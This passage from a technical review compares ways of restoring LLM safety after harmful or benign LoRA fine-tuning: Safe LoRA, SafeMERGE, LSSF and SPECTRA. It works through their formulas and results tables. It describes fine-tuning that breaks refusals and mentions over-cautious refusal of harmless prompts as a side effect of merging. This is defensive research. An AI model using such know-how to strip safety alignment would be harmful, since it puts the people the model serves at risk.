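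C also depends on the size of V. Making V ten times smaller makes C ten times smaller, but leaves a true projection unchanged. With V = diag(0.2, 0.05), the multipliers are 0.19 and 0.01, so C shrinks any update by at least 80%, while the drift scores stay the same as before.

Both formulas probably come from confusing a matrix with a vector. Hsu and colleagues justify the method by treating V as a single vector in the space of all possible weight matrices. For one vector v, the exact formula reduces to vvᵀ/‖v‖², which has the same form as the fast one except that the norm is squared. But the calculation uses V as a matrix with 4,096 columns, so the exact formula projects onto everything those columns span.

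Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report that both versions work on Llama-2. After training on purely harmful data, the fast matrix gave a harmfulness score of 1.055 and an MT-Bench score of 6.34, and the exact matrix gave 1.18 and 5.96. After training on Alpaca, the fast matrix gave 1.05 and 6.35, and the exact matrix gave 1.06 and 6.3. The exact matrix can't have been the identity in the harmful-data experiment, even if the formula implies that it was, because the model trained on harmful data would then have kept its unrepaired scores of 4.66 and 4.54.

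Numerical error is one possible explanation. Inverting VᵀV squares the ratio between V's largest and smallest singular values. That ratio is typically in the thousands or more for a random square matrix of this size, and its square reaches the limits of 32-bit arithmetic. V might also lack full rank in some modules. Either way, the comparison doesn't show that an exact projection restores safety, since a correctly computed one would leave the update unchanged in any module where V has full rank.

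The main results come from the fast version. Its scores in this comparison, 1.055 and 6.34, match those in the main experiment on harmful data.

### Whether the repair mostly deletes updates

The multipliers in the fast matrix add up to ‖V‖, so their average across 4,096 directions is ‖V‖/4,096. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries, which measures how far alignment training moved a typical weight. In their experiments for DARE, Yu and colleagues found that the entries of ordinary fine-tuning updates were around 0.002. If V's entries are about that size, the average multiplier is about 0.002, and C removes about 99.8% of an update along an average direction.

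C would shrink some directions less. With entries of that size, ‖V‖ is about 8, so C leaves a direction at full strength or more only if that direction accounts for at least an eighth of V's squared length. If a domain update happened to lie mostly along such directions, much of it would survive. Comparing the length of CΔW with that of ΔW in each flagged module would show how much. Hsu and colleagues instead report cosine scores and a distance measure, 1/(1 + ‖CΔW − ΔW‖), which was lower after purely harmful training (0.45) than after mixed dialogues (0.73) or Alpaca (0.80). They read the low value as a sign that harmful training had moved the weights in an unsafe direction, so they corrected every module. But if CΔW is close to zero, the measure is approximately 1/(1 + ‖ΔW‖), and a low value means only that the update is large.

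The experiment on purely harmful data closely fits the deletion reading. Setting every update to zero restores the aligned model, so that model's scores show what complete deletion would achieve. On Llama-2, Safe LoRA scored 1.055 for harmfulness and 6.34 on MT-Bench, against 1.058 and 6.31 for the aligned model, and both had an attack success rate of 3.03%. The Llama-3 result is stronger evidence because training on harmful data had for some reason raised the model's MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 5.05. Safe LoRA removed this improvement along with the harm, so discarding the fine-tuned update would have worked equally well.

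This could also explain why the choice of V seems to have little effect, a finding that appears to support the method. Hsu and colleagues built V once with the base model and once with a copy of the aligned model that they had broken with a few harmful examples, and the repaired models had almost the same harmfulness scores. Djuhera and colleagues similarly found that most of the projections on Qwen-2 stayed the same when they replaced the base model with a model trained on 500 safety examples, and that the change mainly affected the scale of τ. Every version of V may capture the same safe directions, but the choice of V would also hardly matter if C removes nearly everything.

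Deletion could explain the results of the dialogue experiments as well as projection could. If Safe LoRA deleted 7 updates on Llama-2, the model would still have the other 57 for writing summaries. A proper control would set the same modules' updates to zero. If it matched Safe LoRA's results, the benefit would come entirely from the choice of modules.

In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) came close to running this control. They used their own distance score, E-DIEM, to flag ten modules in each model, then compared two repairs. SPLoRA deletes the flagged updates, and SRLoRA replaces them with their projections, as Safe LoRA does. E-DIEM shifts and rescales every module's distance by the same amounts, so it picks the ten modules in which projection changes the update most. The training data again included 100 harmful examples, except in the last row.

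| Model | Training data | Rouge-1 (%): unrepaired / projected / deleted | Attack success (%): unrepaired / projected / deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Dialogues and harmful | 31.04 / 31.12 / 30.86 | 25.32 / 6.73 / 6.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Dialogues and harmful | 30.94 / 30.46 / 31.12 | 22.52 / 6.23 / 5.73 |
| Llama-3-8B | Dialogues and harmful | 35.35 / 36.91 / 37.82 | 23.52 / 9.07 / 8.85 |
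| Gemma-7B | Dialogues and harmful | 32.61 / 33.34 / 34.32 | 70.46 / 29.65 / 25.64 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca and harmful | 24.32 / 26.28 / 25.32 | 80.81 / 7.32 / 7.18 |
| Gemma-7B | Alpaca and harmful | 27.57 / 25.40 / 27.92 | 85.32 / 15.43 / 14.31 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 24.57 / 25.63 / 25.03 | 25.23 / 5.85 / 4.61 |

Deletion gave a lower attack success rate in six of the seven cases and a higher Rouge score in four. Most of the differences are too small to mean much, and projection had slightly better harmfulness scores from GPT-4 in four cases. So there is no sign that the projected updates contained anything worth keeping. Deletion and projection both had lower attack success rates than Safe LoRA in every case, which suggests that the choice of modules matters more than whether their updates are projected or deleted.

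There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Ao and colleagues define their projection by the exact formula, which should have left most updates untouched, yet SRLoRA clearly changed the models. One of their harmfulness scores is 0.79, below the scale's minimum of 1. Deleting more modules also didn't make Llama-2 steadily safer. The attack success rate was 7.93% with 5 modules deleted, 6.92% with 10, 7.56% with 15 and 8.62% with 20, while Rouge fell from 30.86% at 10 modules to 28.48% at 20. A test with Safe LoRA's own drift score and fast matrix would be more convincing.

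Even if the repair is mostly deletion, it could still be a good one, because removing a ninth of the updates gets rid of most of the harm and lowers the Rouge score by one point. But it would undermine Hsu and colleagues' explanation that the repaired update lies where the low-rank solutions and the safe solutions overlap. It would also make the method easier to improve, because deleting an update requires only a good way to choose the module, with no need for a matrix.

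### Results from other groups

Two groups have since run Safe LoRA on newer models, with mixed results. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for their own softer projection. They trained two models on 19,000 instruction examples with detailed constraints, such as a required format, plus 1,000 unsafe examples. They measured skill with IFEval, and safety by the share of AdvBench prompts that the model didn't refuse.

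On Gemma-3-4B, Safe LoRA cut that share from 48.9% to 4.0% and slightly raised the IFEval score, from 84.4% to 85.1%. It failed on Llama-3.2-3B, where the share rose from 60.6% to 62.1%, compared with 2.7% for the aligned model, and IFEval fell from 83.0% to 80.9%. These results used a threshold of 0.5, the default in the released code. The threshold of 0.35 that worked for Hsu and colleagues flagged so few modules here that it made almost no difference. A higher threshold might have worked on the Llama model, but finding it would have required testing the model on harmful prompts.

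Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also tested SPLoRA with ten modules deleted, which left 52.3% of harmful prompts unrefused on Llama and 50.2% on Gemma. Safe LoRA left only 4.0% unrefused on Gemma, which is the best evidence that projection can restore refusals that deletion can't. But the two methods choose modules differently, and Safe LoRA's threshold of 0.5 may have flagged far more than ten, so the gap could come entirely from the number of modules corrected.

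Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested the more ordinary case of training data with nothing harmful in it. They adapted the official code and trained four models on tasks with checkable answers, varying the LoRA rank, the modules adapted and the number of passes. For each model, they reported the most accurate plain LoRA version and both the most accurate and the safest Safe LoRA versions. They used Llama Guard to classify the answers to 1,840 harmful prompts. Each cell gives the results for the aligned model, plain LoRA, the most accurate Safe LoRA version and the safest one, in that order.

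| Task | Model | Accuracy (%) | Harmfulness rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7 / 35.8 / 32.7 / 31.1 | 9.4 / 11.2 / 7.2 / 5.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9 / 68.5 / 67.8 / 49.7 | 5.1 / 6.9 / 3.2 / 2.5 |
| | Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 / 72.8 / 79.1 / 78.1 | 27.0 / 8.5 / 6.9 / 6.6 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 44.4 / 76.8 / 81.6 / 71.0 | 6.8 / 7.0 / 5.9 / 5.1 |
| Science questions | Llama-3.2-1B | 26.1 / 55.4 / 47.4 / 46.3 | 9.4 / 10.8 / 8.3 / 6.0 |
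| | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.1 / 74.1 / 69.9 / 67.7 | 5.1 / 3.6 / 6.7 / 3.3 |
| | Qwen-3-4B | 29.5 / 75.3 / 76.8 / 76.8 | 27.0 / 14.2 / 8.3 / 8.3 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 23.7 / 77.7 / 75.9 / 67.8 | 6.8 / 5.7 / 9.7 / 6.6 |

They also used two tasks with one-word answers, which left some models answering harmful requests with a single letter. Across all sixteen combinations of model and task, the most accurate Safe LoRA version had a harmfulness rate that was lower than plain LoRA's in eleven and higher in five. It was less accurate in eleven, more accurate in four and equally accurate in one. Plain LoRA had done little damage in many of these cases, so Safe LoRA had little to repair.

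The loss of skill was largest on the science questions, where the smaller Llama model lost at least 8 points of accuracy. On GSM8K, the result for Llama-3.1-8B depends almost entirely on the version. The most accurate version lost less than a point of accuracy and more than halved the harmfulness rate. The safest version lost 83% of the accuracy that training had added, which left it close to the aligned model's accuracy, as heavy deletion would. But its harmfulness rate was also half the aligned model's, which deletion alone wouldn't explain. The safest version was 18 points less accurate than the most accurate one, and its harmfulness rate was 0.7 points lower.

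## The case for merging drifting layers with a safety-tuned model

Safe LoRA can only reshape what fine-tuning put into a module, and its only source of safe behaviour is the aligned model. Djuhera and colleagues argue that projection therefore tends to restore too little safety, and that a drifting module needs safe weights added to it. Their method, SafeMERGE, finds drifting modules the same way Safe LoRA does but blends each one with the matching module from a safety-tuned model. The first version of the paper, posted in March 2025, covers two models, and the version in Findings of ACL 2026 covers four.

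### How SafeMERGE works

The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the aligned model on the domain task with LoRA, which gives each module an update ΔW.
2. Train a safety-tuned model on 100 to 2,500 safe answers to harmful requests. It supplies a safe update ΔW_s for each module.
3. Compute each domain module's drift score with Safe LoRA's fast matrix, C.
4. If the score is below τ, replace ΔW with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_s. Otherwise leave the module alone.

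Take V = diag(2, 0.5) again, for which C ≈ diag(1.94, 0.12), and suppose the domain update is (1, 2). Multiplying it by C gives (1.94, 0.24), so the drift score is

(1 × 1.94 + 2 × 0.24) / (2.24 × 1.96) ≈ 0.55

With τ at 0.7, this module needs correcting. If safety training moved the same module by (0.5, −1) and α is 0.8, the merged update is

0.8 × (1, 2) + 0.2 × (0.5, −1) = (0.9, 1.4)

Interpolating with the aligned model at the same α would have given (0.8, 1.6), so the merge differs only by adding a fifth of the safe update. Safe LoRA would have replaced the update with (1.94, 0.24).

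The merged update has a drift score of only 0.62, so it would still fail the test. SafeMERGE doesn't require it to pass, because it uses the score only to choose which modules to merge with the safety-tuned model.

Merging also preserves most of the domain update. If all 64 modules of Llama-2 had updates of equal size, merging 28 of them at α = 0.8 would remove less than 9% of the total.

Like Safe LoRA's edit, the merge itself takes little compute, though the sum of two rank-8 updates can have rank 16, so a merged module may need larger LoRA matrices than the original.

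### Where the safe weights come from

The safe answers come from a dataset that Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* from questions people had written to provoke harmful responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each question as an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide, and then wrote a safe response, usually a refusal. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the reworded ones.

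Djuhera and colleagues trained on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 of these examples and kept the safest model. The training works well on its own. In *SafeCOMM*, a companion study of telecom models, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) report that 1,000 examples cut the harmfulness rate on DirectHarm4 from 11.3% to 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 18.2% to 7.5% for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct.

One safety-tuned model can repair any number of domain models that start from the same aligned model. That would suit a company that hosts hundreds of customers' LoRA updates, because it wouldn't need the customers' training data.

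### Results on mathematics and medical questions

The main experiments use four aligned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each trained with rank-8 LoRA on either GSM8K or PubMedQA. At the thresholds Djuhera and colleagues chose, SafeMERGE merged 28 of 64 modules in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the two Qwen models. The merging was selective for Llama, but less obviously so for Qwen, where it changed about 60% of the modules.

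They compared it with Safe LoRA and with SafeInstruct, which mixes safe answers into the domain training data. The table gives harmfulness rates on DirectHarm4.

| Model | Task | Aligned (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Safe LoRA (%) | SafeInstruct (%) | SafeMERGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 5.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| | PubMedQA | 5.0 | 12.5 | 10.7 | 12.2 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 11.3 | 28.3 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
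| | PubMedQA | 11.3 | 23.5 | 16.7 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | GSM8K | 18.2 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| | PubMedQA | 18.2 | 26.0 | 19.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 14.2 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 12.5 | 10.1 |
| | PubMedQA | 14.2 | 20.2 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 11.1 |

SafeMERGE was safer than Safe LoRA in all eight cases, and also in all eight on HEx-PHI. It was safer than SafeInstruct in fourteen of the sixteen comparisons and tied in the other two. Any single gap could be due to chance. For example, the 3.7-point gap between SafeMERGE and SafeInstruct on Llama-3.1 after mathematics training has a standard error of about 2.2 points. But the direction of the gaps is consistent, and the second guard model, ShieldGemma, gave rates within a point of Llama Guard's in all of these cases.

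The results for domain skill are closer, as these accuracy figures for the two older models show.

| Model | Task | Aligned (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Safe LoRA (%) | SafeInstruct (%) | SafeMERGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 22.7 | 27.4 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| | PubMedQA | 55.2 | 72.6 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | GSM8K | 58.4 | 70.1 | 74.4 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| | PubMedQA | 73.6 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |

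On Llama-2, SafeMERGE kept 91% of the gain in mathematics and 98% of the gain on medical questions, slightly more than the other two repairs. The March 2025 version also credits SafeMERGE with the highest skill on Qwen-2, but Safe LoRA scored higher on both tasks. All three repairs beat the unrepaired Qwen-2 model, so on that model the full domain update was apparently larger than it needed to be, much as Farn and colleagues found when they merged fine-tuned models with their aligned versions. (RESTA, which Djuhera and colleagues also ran, lost more skill than any of these.)

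The comparison with Safe LoRA is slightly unfair because Safe LoRA uses no safety data, while SafeMERGE uses up to 2,500 examples. SafeInstruct is a fairer comparison, but these experiments probably understate how well it can perform. When the number of safety examples rose from 1,000 to 2,500, SafeInstruct's harmfulness rate on DirectHarm4 fell in all eight cases, and its domain skill rose or stayed the same. Djuhera and colleagues stopped at 2,500, so more examples might have closed some of the gap with SafeMERGE. On PubMedQA, 2,500 examples are only 1.2% of the training data, less than half the share that Bianchi and colleagues recommend.

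The SafeInstruct results also look noisy. Llama-2 trained on PubMedQA with 100 safety examples mixed in gave harmful answers to 26.0% of the DirectHarm4 prompts, compared with 12.5% without them. The safety examples are very unlikely to have doubled the rate of harmful answers. Djuhera and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which may explain part of the difference, but with 400 prompts this should account for only a few percentage points. The rest presumably comes from differences between training runs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues likewise saw large fluctuations in harmfulness when they trained Qwen models on some datasets.

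### Telecom tasks

Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on three sets of telecom questions: TeleData (600,000 examples), TeleQnA (8,000) and TSpecLLM (80). They held out a fifth of each for testing and used another language model, Mixtral, to decide whether the answers were correct.

These experiments compare merging with projection more cleanly because both methods used the same thresholds. The drift score depends only on the domain update and V, so both methods would have flagged the same modules and differed only in how they repaired them. These are the TeleData results for the aligned, fine-tuned, Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE models, in that order.

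| Model | Accuracy on TeleData (%) | Harmfulness rate on DirectHarm4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.0 / 38.7 / 37.3 / 38.5 | 5.0 / 36.7 / 10.2 / 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7 / 47.6 / 46.7 / 47.3 | 11.3 / 27.0 / 12.7 / 8.7 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 34.7 / 48.8 / 46.5 / 48.8 | 18.2 / 34.5 / 21.8 / 12.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.8 / 53.8 / 49.8 / 54.1 | 14.2 / 29.7 / 19.7 / 11.5 |

SafeMERGE was both safer and more accurate than Safe LoRA in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, and it kept at least 96% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. Safe LoRA lost 29% of that gain for Qwen-2.5 on TeleData. This difference would be expected if projection mostly deletes the flagged updates while merging keeps 70% of them. SafeInstruct was nearly as accurate as SafeMERGE, and sometimes slightly more accurate, but it was less safe in every case. The TSpecLLM figures are weak evidence because they rest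 on only 16 questions, a fifth of the 80 examples.

Merging both shrinks the domain update and adds a safe one. Shrinking the same modules to 70% without adding anything would show how much the safe update contributes, but Djuhera and colleagues don't report such a run. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) tested a version of SafeMERGE that zeroes flagged layers, and that version matched a finer-grained repair on ordinary safety and capability tests.

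SafeCOMM also tests for harm specific to telecoms, using 125 harmful prompts that experts wrote on subjects such as radio interference and bypassing authentication. Training Llama-2 on TeleData raised its rate of harmful responses to these prompts from 2.3% to 28.0%. Safe LoRA reduced the rate to 6.5%, SafeInstruct to 5.5% and SafeMERGE to 3.5%. The safety examples contained nothing about telecoms, and adding some telecom refusals made no noticeable difference, so a general safety-tuned model seems to be enough here.

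The same study tested the repairs on two public telecom models whose safety was much more damaged. Their developers had continued pretraining on telecom text and then taught the models to follow instructions, without safety examples. Each cell lists the results for the unrepaired model, Safe LoRA, SafeInstruct and SafeMERGE, in that order.

| Model | Accuracy on TeleQnA (%) | Harmfulness rate on DirectHarm4 (%) |
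|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Tele | 53.9 / 52.1 / 52.9 / 53.4 | 78.2 / 22.8 / 15.5 / 14.3 |
| Gemma-2B-Tele | 58.3 / 57.4 / 57.9 / 58.2 | 77.7 / 21.5 / 13.5 / 11.9 |

These results are striking, and I'd like to believe them, but they need a clear procedure behind them. Djuhera and colleagues say they extracted LoRA updates from the two models but don't say how. Continued pretraining changes every weight, often by a lot, and a low-rank update can capture only part of that change. What the repair did depends heavily on whether the repaired models kept the rest of the change.

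SafeMERGE also examines where in an answer the repair takes effect. On harmful telecom prompts, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models differed from the unsafe base model mainly in their first few words, after which their predictions converged with the base model's. The SafeMERGE version stayed close to the aligned model from the first words on. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that starting an answer with a refusal phrase restores most refusals.

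### Choosing the settings

SafeMERGE has two numbers to tune, the threshold τ and the merging weight α, where Safe LoRA has one. For mathematics, Qwen-2 did best with τ at 0.65 and α at 0.7. Both Llama models did best with α at 0.8, but Llama-3.1 needed a slightly higher τ than Llama-2 (0.75 against 0.7). Values of α between 0.6 and 0.9 generally worked well. Raising τ merges more modules, which improves safety but lowers task performance somewhat. At τ = 1, the method interpolates the whole model with the safety-tuned one. Merging just eight modules reduced harmfulness substantially.

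The two settings depend on each other, since merging a smaller share of the safe weights into more modules can have the same effect as merging a larger share into fewer. That may explain why the reported optimum varies. SafeCOMM gives a threshold of about 0.6 for the telecom tasks, while the SafeMERGE paper gives 0.65 to 0.75, even though most of the scores in the two papers are identical. At least one paper must be describing the settings imprecisely.

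Djuhera and colleagues also tried two other ways of combining the updates. DARE, the random deletion method that RESTA uses, gave nearly the same results as plain linear merging, but TIES did much worse. TIES sets the smallest entries in each update to zero, picks the sign with the larger total at each remaining position, and averages only the entries with that sign. If the domain update has 0.03 in some position and the safe update has −0.01, a linear merge with α = 0.8 gives 0.022, whereas TIES discards the safe entry.

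| Model | Task | Accuracy (%): aligned / linear / TIES | DirectHarm4 (%): aligned / linear / TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 22.7 / 27.0 / 26.5 | 5.0 / 7.5 / 5.8 |
| | PubMedQA | 55.2 / 72.2 / 55.2 | 5.0 / 8.1 / 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 73.8 / 78.5 / 74.2 | 11.3 / 8.8 / 12.9 |
| | PubMedQA | 74.4 / 79.0 / 74.6 | 11.3 / 9.1 / 13.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | GSM8K | 58.4 / 72.9 / 60.7 | 18.2 / 8.2 / 15.8 |
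| | PubMedQA | 73.6 / 80.3 / 75.4 | 18.2 / 8.5 / 18.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 54.6 / 78.4 / 56.7 | 14.2 / 10.1 / 15.5 |
| | PubMedQA | 73.2 / 79.5 / 75.1 | 14.2 / 11.1 / 14.4 |

Djuhera and colleagues suggest that TIES fails to suppress harmful directions and may even reinforce them. A simpler explanation is that TIES removed most of both updates, because in seven of the eight cases the merged model is close to the aligned model in both skill and safety. But the modules above the threshold should have kept their domain updates whichever rule merged the others, so perhaps the TIES runs used a higher threshold.

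*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) compared several rules for merging a user's LoRA update with a safety update, including TIES. The paper's own rule removes the parts of the safety update that interfere with the user's update. Some of the other rules reduced harmful answers slightly more but lost more accuracy. The paper trained its user updates with a method designed to keep harmful behavior out of them, so the ranking may not carry over to SafeMERGE.

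A more serious concern is that Djuhera and colleagues chose their settings on the same prompts that they used to report the results, which makes the best of many settings look better than it is. If twenty settings were equally safe, with independent errors, the best-scoring one would appear almost 3 points safer than its true rate on 400 prompts. The real bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring settings produce similar models. But Djuhera and colleagues tried only four settings for SafeInstruct, so the bias could account for some of SafeMERGE's lead over it.

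They reply that DirectHarm4 and HEx-PHI have no separate validation prompts and that earlier studies, including those behind the baselines, tuned in the same way. They also ran a check on Llama-3.1 after mathematics training, choosing the settings on 20% of the data and testing on the other 80%. The chosen threshold was again about 0.7, and the scores were consistent with the main results. They conclude that the settings reflect the structure of the model rather than the test data, but one model and one task are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The check does make it unlikely that tuning produced the whole improvement. It is weaker evidence about the gaps between methods, because they didn't retune the baselines in the same way.

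### What the safety-tuned model costs and contributes

Merging with a safety-tuned model can make the repaired model safer than the original aligned model. It did so on both safety tests for Llama-3.1, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5, after both mathematics and medical training. Qwen-2 benefited most, with its DirectHarm4 rate falling to less than half the aligned model's. Llama-2, which started much safer, never got back to its original rate. Projection isn't designed to do this, and on DirectHarm4 Safe LoRA never got below the aligned model's rate in these experiments. This improvement is the strongest argument for SafeMERGE, because many aligned models aren't especially safe to begin with.

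After Qwen-2 was fine-tuned on TeleData, merging closed 83% of the gap between the fine-tuned model's harmfulness rate and the safety-tuned model's, although the safe weights made up only 30% of the mix and were added only in the flagged modules. This disproportionate effect would be expected if refusals return abruptly once the weights are back inside Peng and colleagues' "safety basin".

Weights from a safety-tuned model can also add protection that the aligned model lacked in some area. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) swapped or blended modules to improve safety in other languages, and the resulting model performed comparably on general tests to one specialised in the target language.

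Merging may also make the model too cautious. When Bianchi and colleagues mixed 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions, their model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to "shoot a photo". SafeMERGE trains its safety-tuned model on safety examples alone, and Djuhera and colleagues picked the version with the fewest harmful answers, which is likely to be among the most cautious. Using only 10% to 40% of its weights should reduce this effect, but not necessarily in proportion, since the safety benefit isn't proportional either.

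Each model's influence on the merge also depends on the size of its update, not just on the mixing weight α. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged a small Gemma model trained to refuse harmful requests with another trained to grade how harmful a medical request was. The merged models still refused more than 80% of attacks but got at most 12.9% of the grades right, worse than guessing among the four options. The two updates barely overlapped in direction, but the refusal update was larger and dominated the result. Training a safety-tuned model for longer could similarly make its update overwhelm a domain update at a previously harmless α, so anyone who retrains the safety-tuned model should probably retune α too.

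*AlignMerge* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) objects that SafeMERGE is a local rule of thumb, with no guarantee that the merged model as a whole stays safe. That is true, but *AlignMerge* doesn't provide a firm guarantee either. Its method optimises the merged weights with penalties for moving in directions that matter for alignment and for falling below a target alignment score, and an optimiser can accept either penalty in exchange for better task performance. The paper reports better alignment than SafeMERGE, but it describes SafeMERGE as reverting modules that deviate from the safety model. The original method compares each update with its own projection and blends the modules that fail, so it isn't clear that *AlignMerge* tested the same method.

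Djuhera and colleagues also didn't test whether SafeMERGE preserves more domain skill than a short round of safety training after domain fine-tuning. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, such a round was enough to restore refusals.

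## The case for correcting directions finer than a layer

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE either leave a module's update alone or change all of it. But a query matrix in Llama-2-7B has almost 17 million weights, and its update may contain both domain skill and damage to safety. Suppose fine-tuning moves a module by 5 along a direction that helps with arithmetic and by −2 along one that supports refusals. Merging at α = 0.8 reduces the arithmetic part to 4 and leaves −1.6 of the damage for the safe update to cancel. A repair that could find the refusal direction would undo the −2 and keep all 5 along the arithmetic direction.

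Whole-module decisions can also lead to too little correction, because a module just above the threshold keeps all its damage. A finer repair could make a small correction in every module.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that Safe LoRA's layer-level edits may overlook finer parameters that the domain task needs. *NeuronTune* (2025) provides some evidence for this, though from DINM, an editing method that changes a chosen share of the weights in a layer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing a large share made the model safe but also caused it to refuse harmless requests and produce repetitive text. Side effects are unsurprising with an edit this large, and the harder problem is choosing a smaller edit that still works.

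### Adding a few safe directions back

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, start from the same kind of safety vector as RESTA. They get it from three passes of training on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers:

δ = W_aligned − W_harmful

They argue that δ mixes a safe direction with side effects that suppress general ability, so they filter it before adding it. For each module, the steps are:

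1. Give the aligned model 128 harmful questions and collect its refusals.
2. Run the questions and refusals through the aligned model and record the module's outputs, with one column per token.
3. Standardise each column and take the singular value decomposition, which gives output directions u₁, u₂, … with singular values σ₁, σ₂, …
4. Keep the first r directions and discard the rest.
5. Project δ onto the directions kept, and add the result to the fine-tuned weights.

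An entropy rule sets r separately for each module. Each direction's share of the total squared size is pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², and the first r directions together have entropy

H_r = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_r log p_r)

The method chooses the smallest r for which H_r divided by the total entropy exceeds a cut-off η. Suppose a module has three directions with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first two hold 90% of the squared size but only 71% of the entropy, so a cut-off of 0.9 keeps all three. Because the rule tends to keep small directions, the result isn't always very low-rank. In one block of Llama-3.1-8B, with η at 0.9, the shares of directions kept in the query and value matrices differed by more than 30 percentage points, so at least one of them kept over 30% of its directions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), by comparison, reports that about 20 directions are enough to restore safety after harmful fine-tuning.

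With the kept directions as the columns of U, the ordinary projection matrix would be P = UUᵀ. Zhou and colleagues also give each direction a weight, which falls from w₁ for the strongest to 1 for the weakest:

wᵢ = 1 + (w₁ − 1)(σᵢ − σ_r)/(σ₁ − σ_r)

P′ = U diag(w₁², …, w_r²) Uᵀ

W_repaired = W_finetuned + cP′δ

where c sets the overall strength. P′ is no longer a true projection unless every weight is 1. With w₁ = 1.5, a value they use in some experiments, it multiplies the strongest direction by 2.25, and applying it twice would multiply that direction by about 5. So the method filters the safety vector and also amplifies what remains.

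Zhou and colleagues tested LSSF on classifying news articles and Yahoo questions by topic, and on answering medical questions in Chinese. Each training set had 50,000 domain examples, apparently with 500 harmful ones mixed in. They used LoRA for classification, full fine-tuning for the medical task, and Llama Guard to judge the refusals. Each cell shows the score before and after repair.

| Model | Task | Domain skill | AdvBench prompts refused (%) | CatQA prompts refused (%) |
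|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | News topics (accuracy, %) | 91 → 92 | 9 → 100 | 19 → 93 |
| | Yahoo topics (accuracy, %) | 68 → 68 | 20 → 100 | 12 → 99 |
| | Medical answers (Rouge-L) | 0.52 → 0.50 | 21 → 99 | 15 → 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | News topics (accuracy, %) | 86 → 85 | 4 → 100 | 12 → 100 |
| | Yahoo topics (accuracy, %) | 63 → 64 | 4 → 100 | 12 → 99 |
| | Medical answers (Rouge-L) | 0.53 → 0.50 | 11 → 99 | 12 → 99 |

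These results are almost suspiciously strong. On each of the three safety tests, the unrepaired Llama model has the same refusal rate after fine-tuning on either of two classification tasks, which may be a copying error. Zhou and colleagues also don't report the aligned model's scores on the domain tasks. An instruction-tuned model can probably sort news articles fairly well without fine-tuning, so an unchanged accuracy of about 90% is little evidence of how much of the newly learned skill survived. The medical task is harder without fine-tuning, and LSSF lowered its Rouge-L score by 0.02 to 0.03.

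A separate experiment is better evidence for filtering. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 99%. But its score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 68.3% to 31.4%, and its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 81.7% to 45.8%. When they added only the part of that change that LSSF kept to the original model, it also refused 99% of the prompts, and it scored 68.2% and 82.4% on the two ability tests. So most of the side effects came from outside the directions that LSSF kept. But they didn't test a scaled-down version of the whole change, which might have kept most of the refusals with less damage.

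The weakest part of the method is how it finds safe directions. It records activity only on harmful questions and refusals, so the largest directions will include whatever the module does with any English text. A comparison with harmless questions would help separate the directions specific to safety from those general ones.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, include such a comparison. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the aligned model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and subtracts its average on harmless ones. The difference, r, is a "refusal direction": adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. SPECTRA then edits the attention-output and feed-forward matrices of one block:

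W′ = W + s·r rᵀΠW

Here s sets the strength, and Π is a projection onto the main output directions on harmful prompts, which SPECTRA finds much as LSSF does. If the module's old output is h, its new output is

h′ = h + s(rᵀΠh)r

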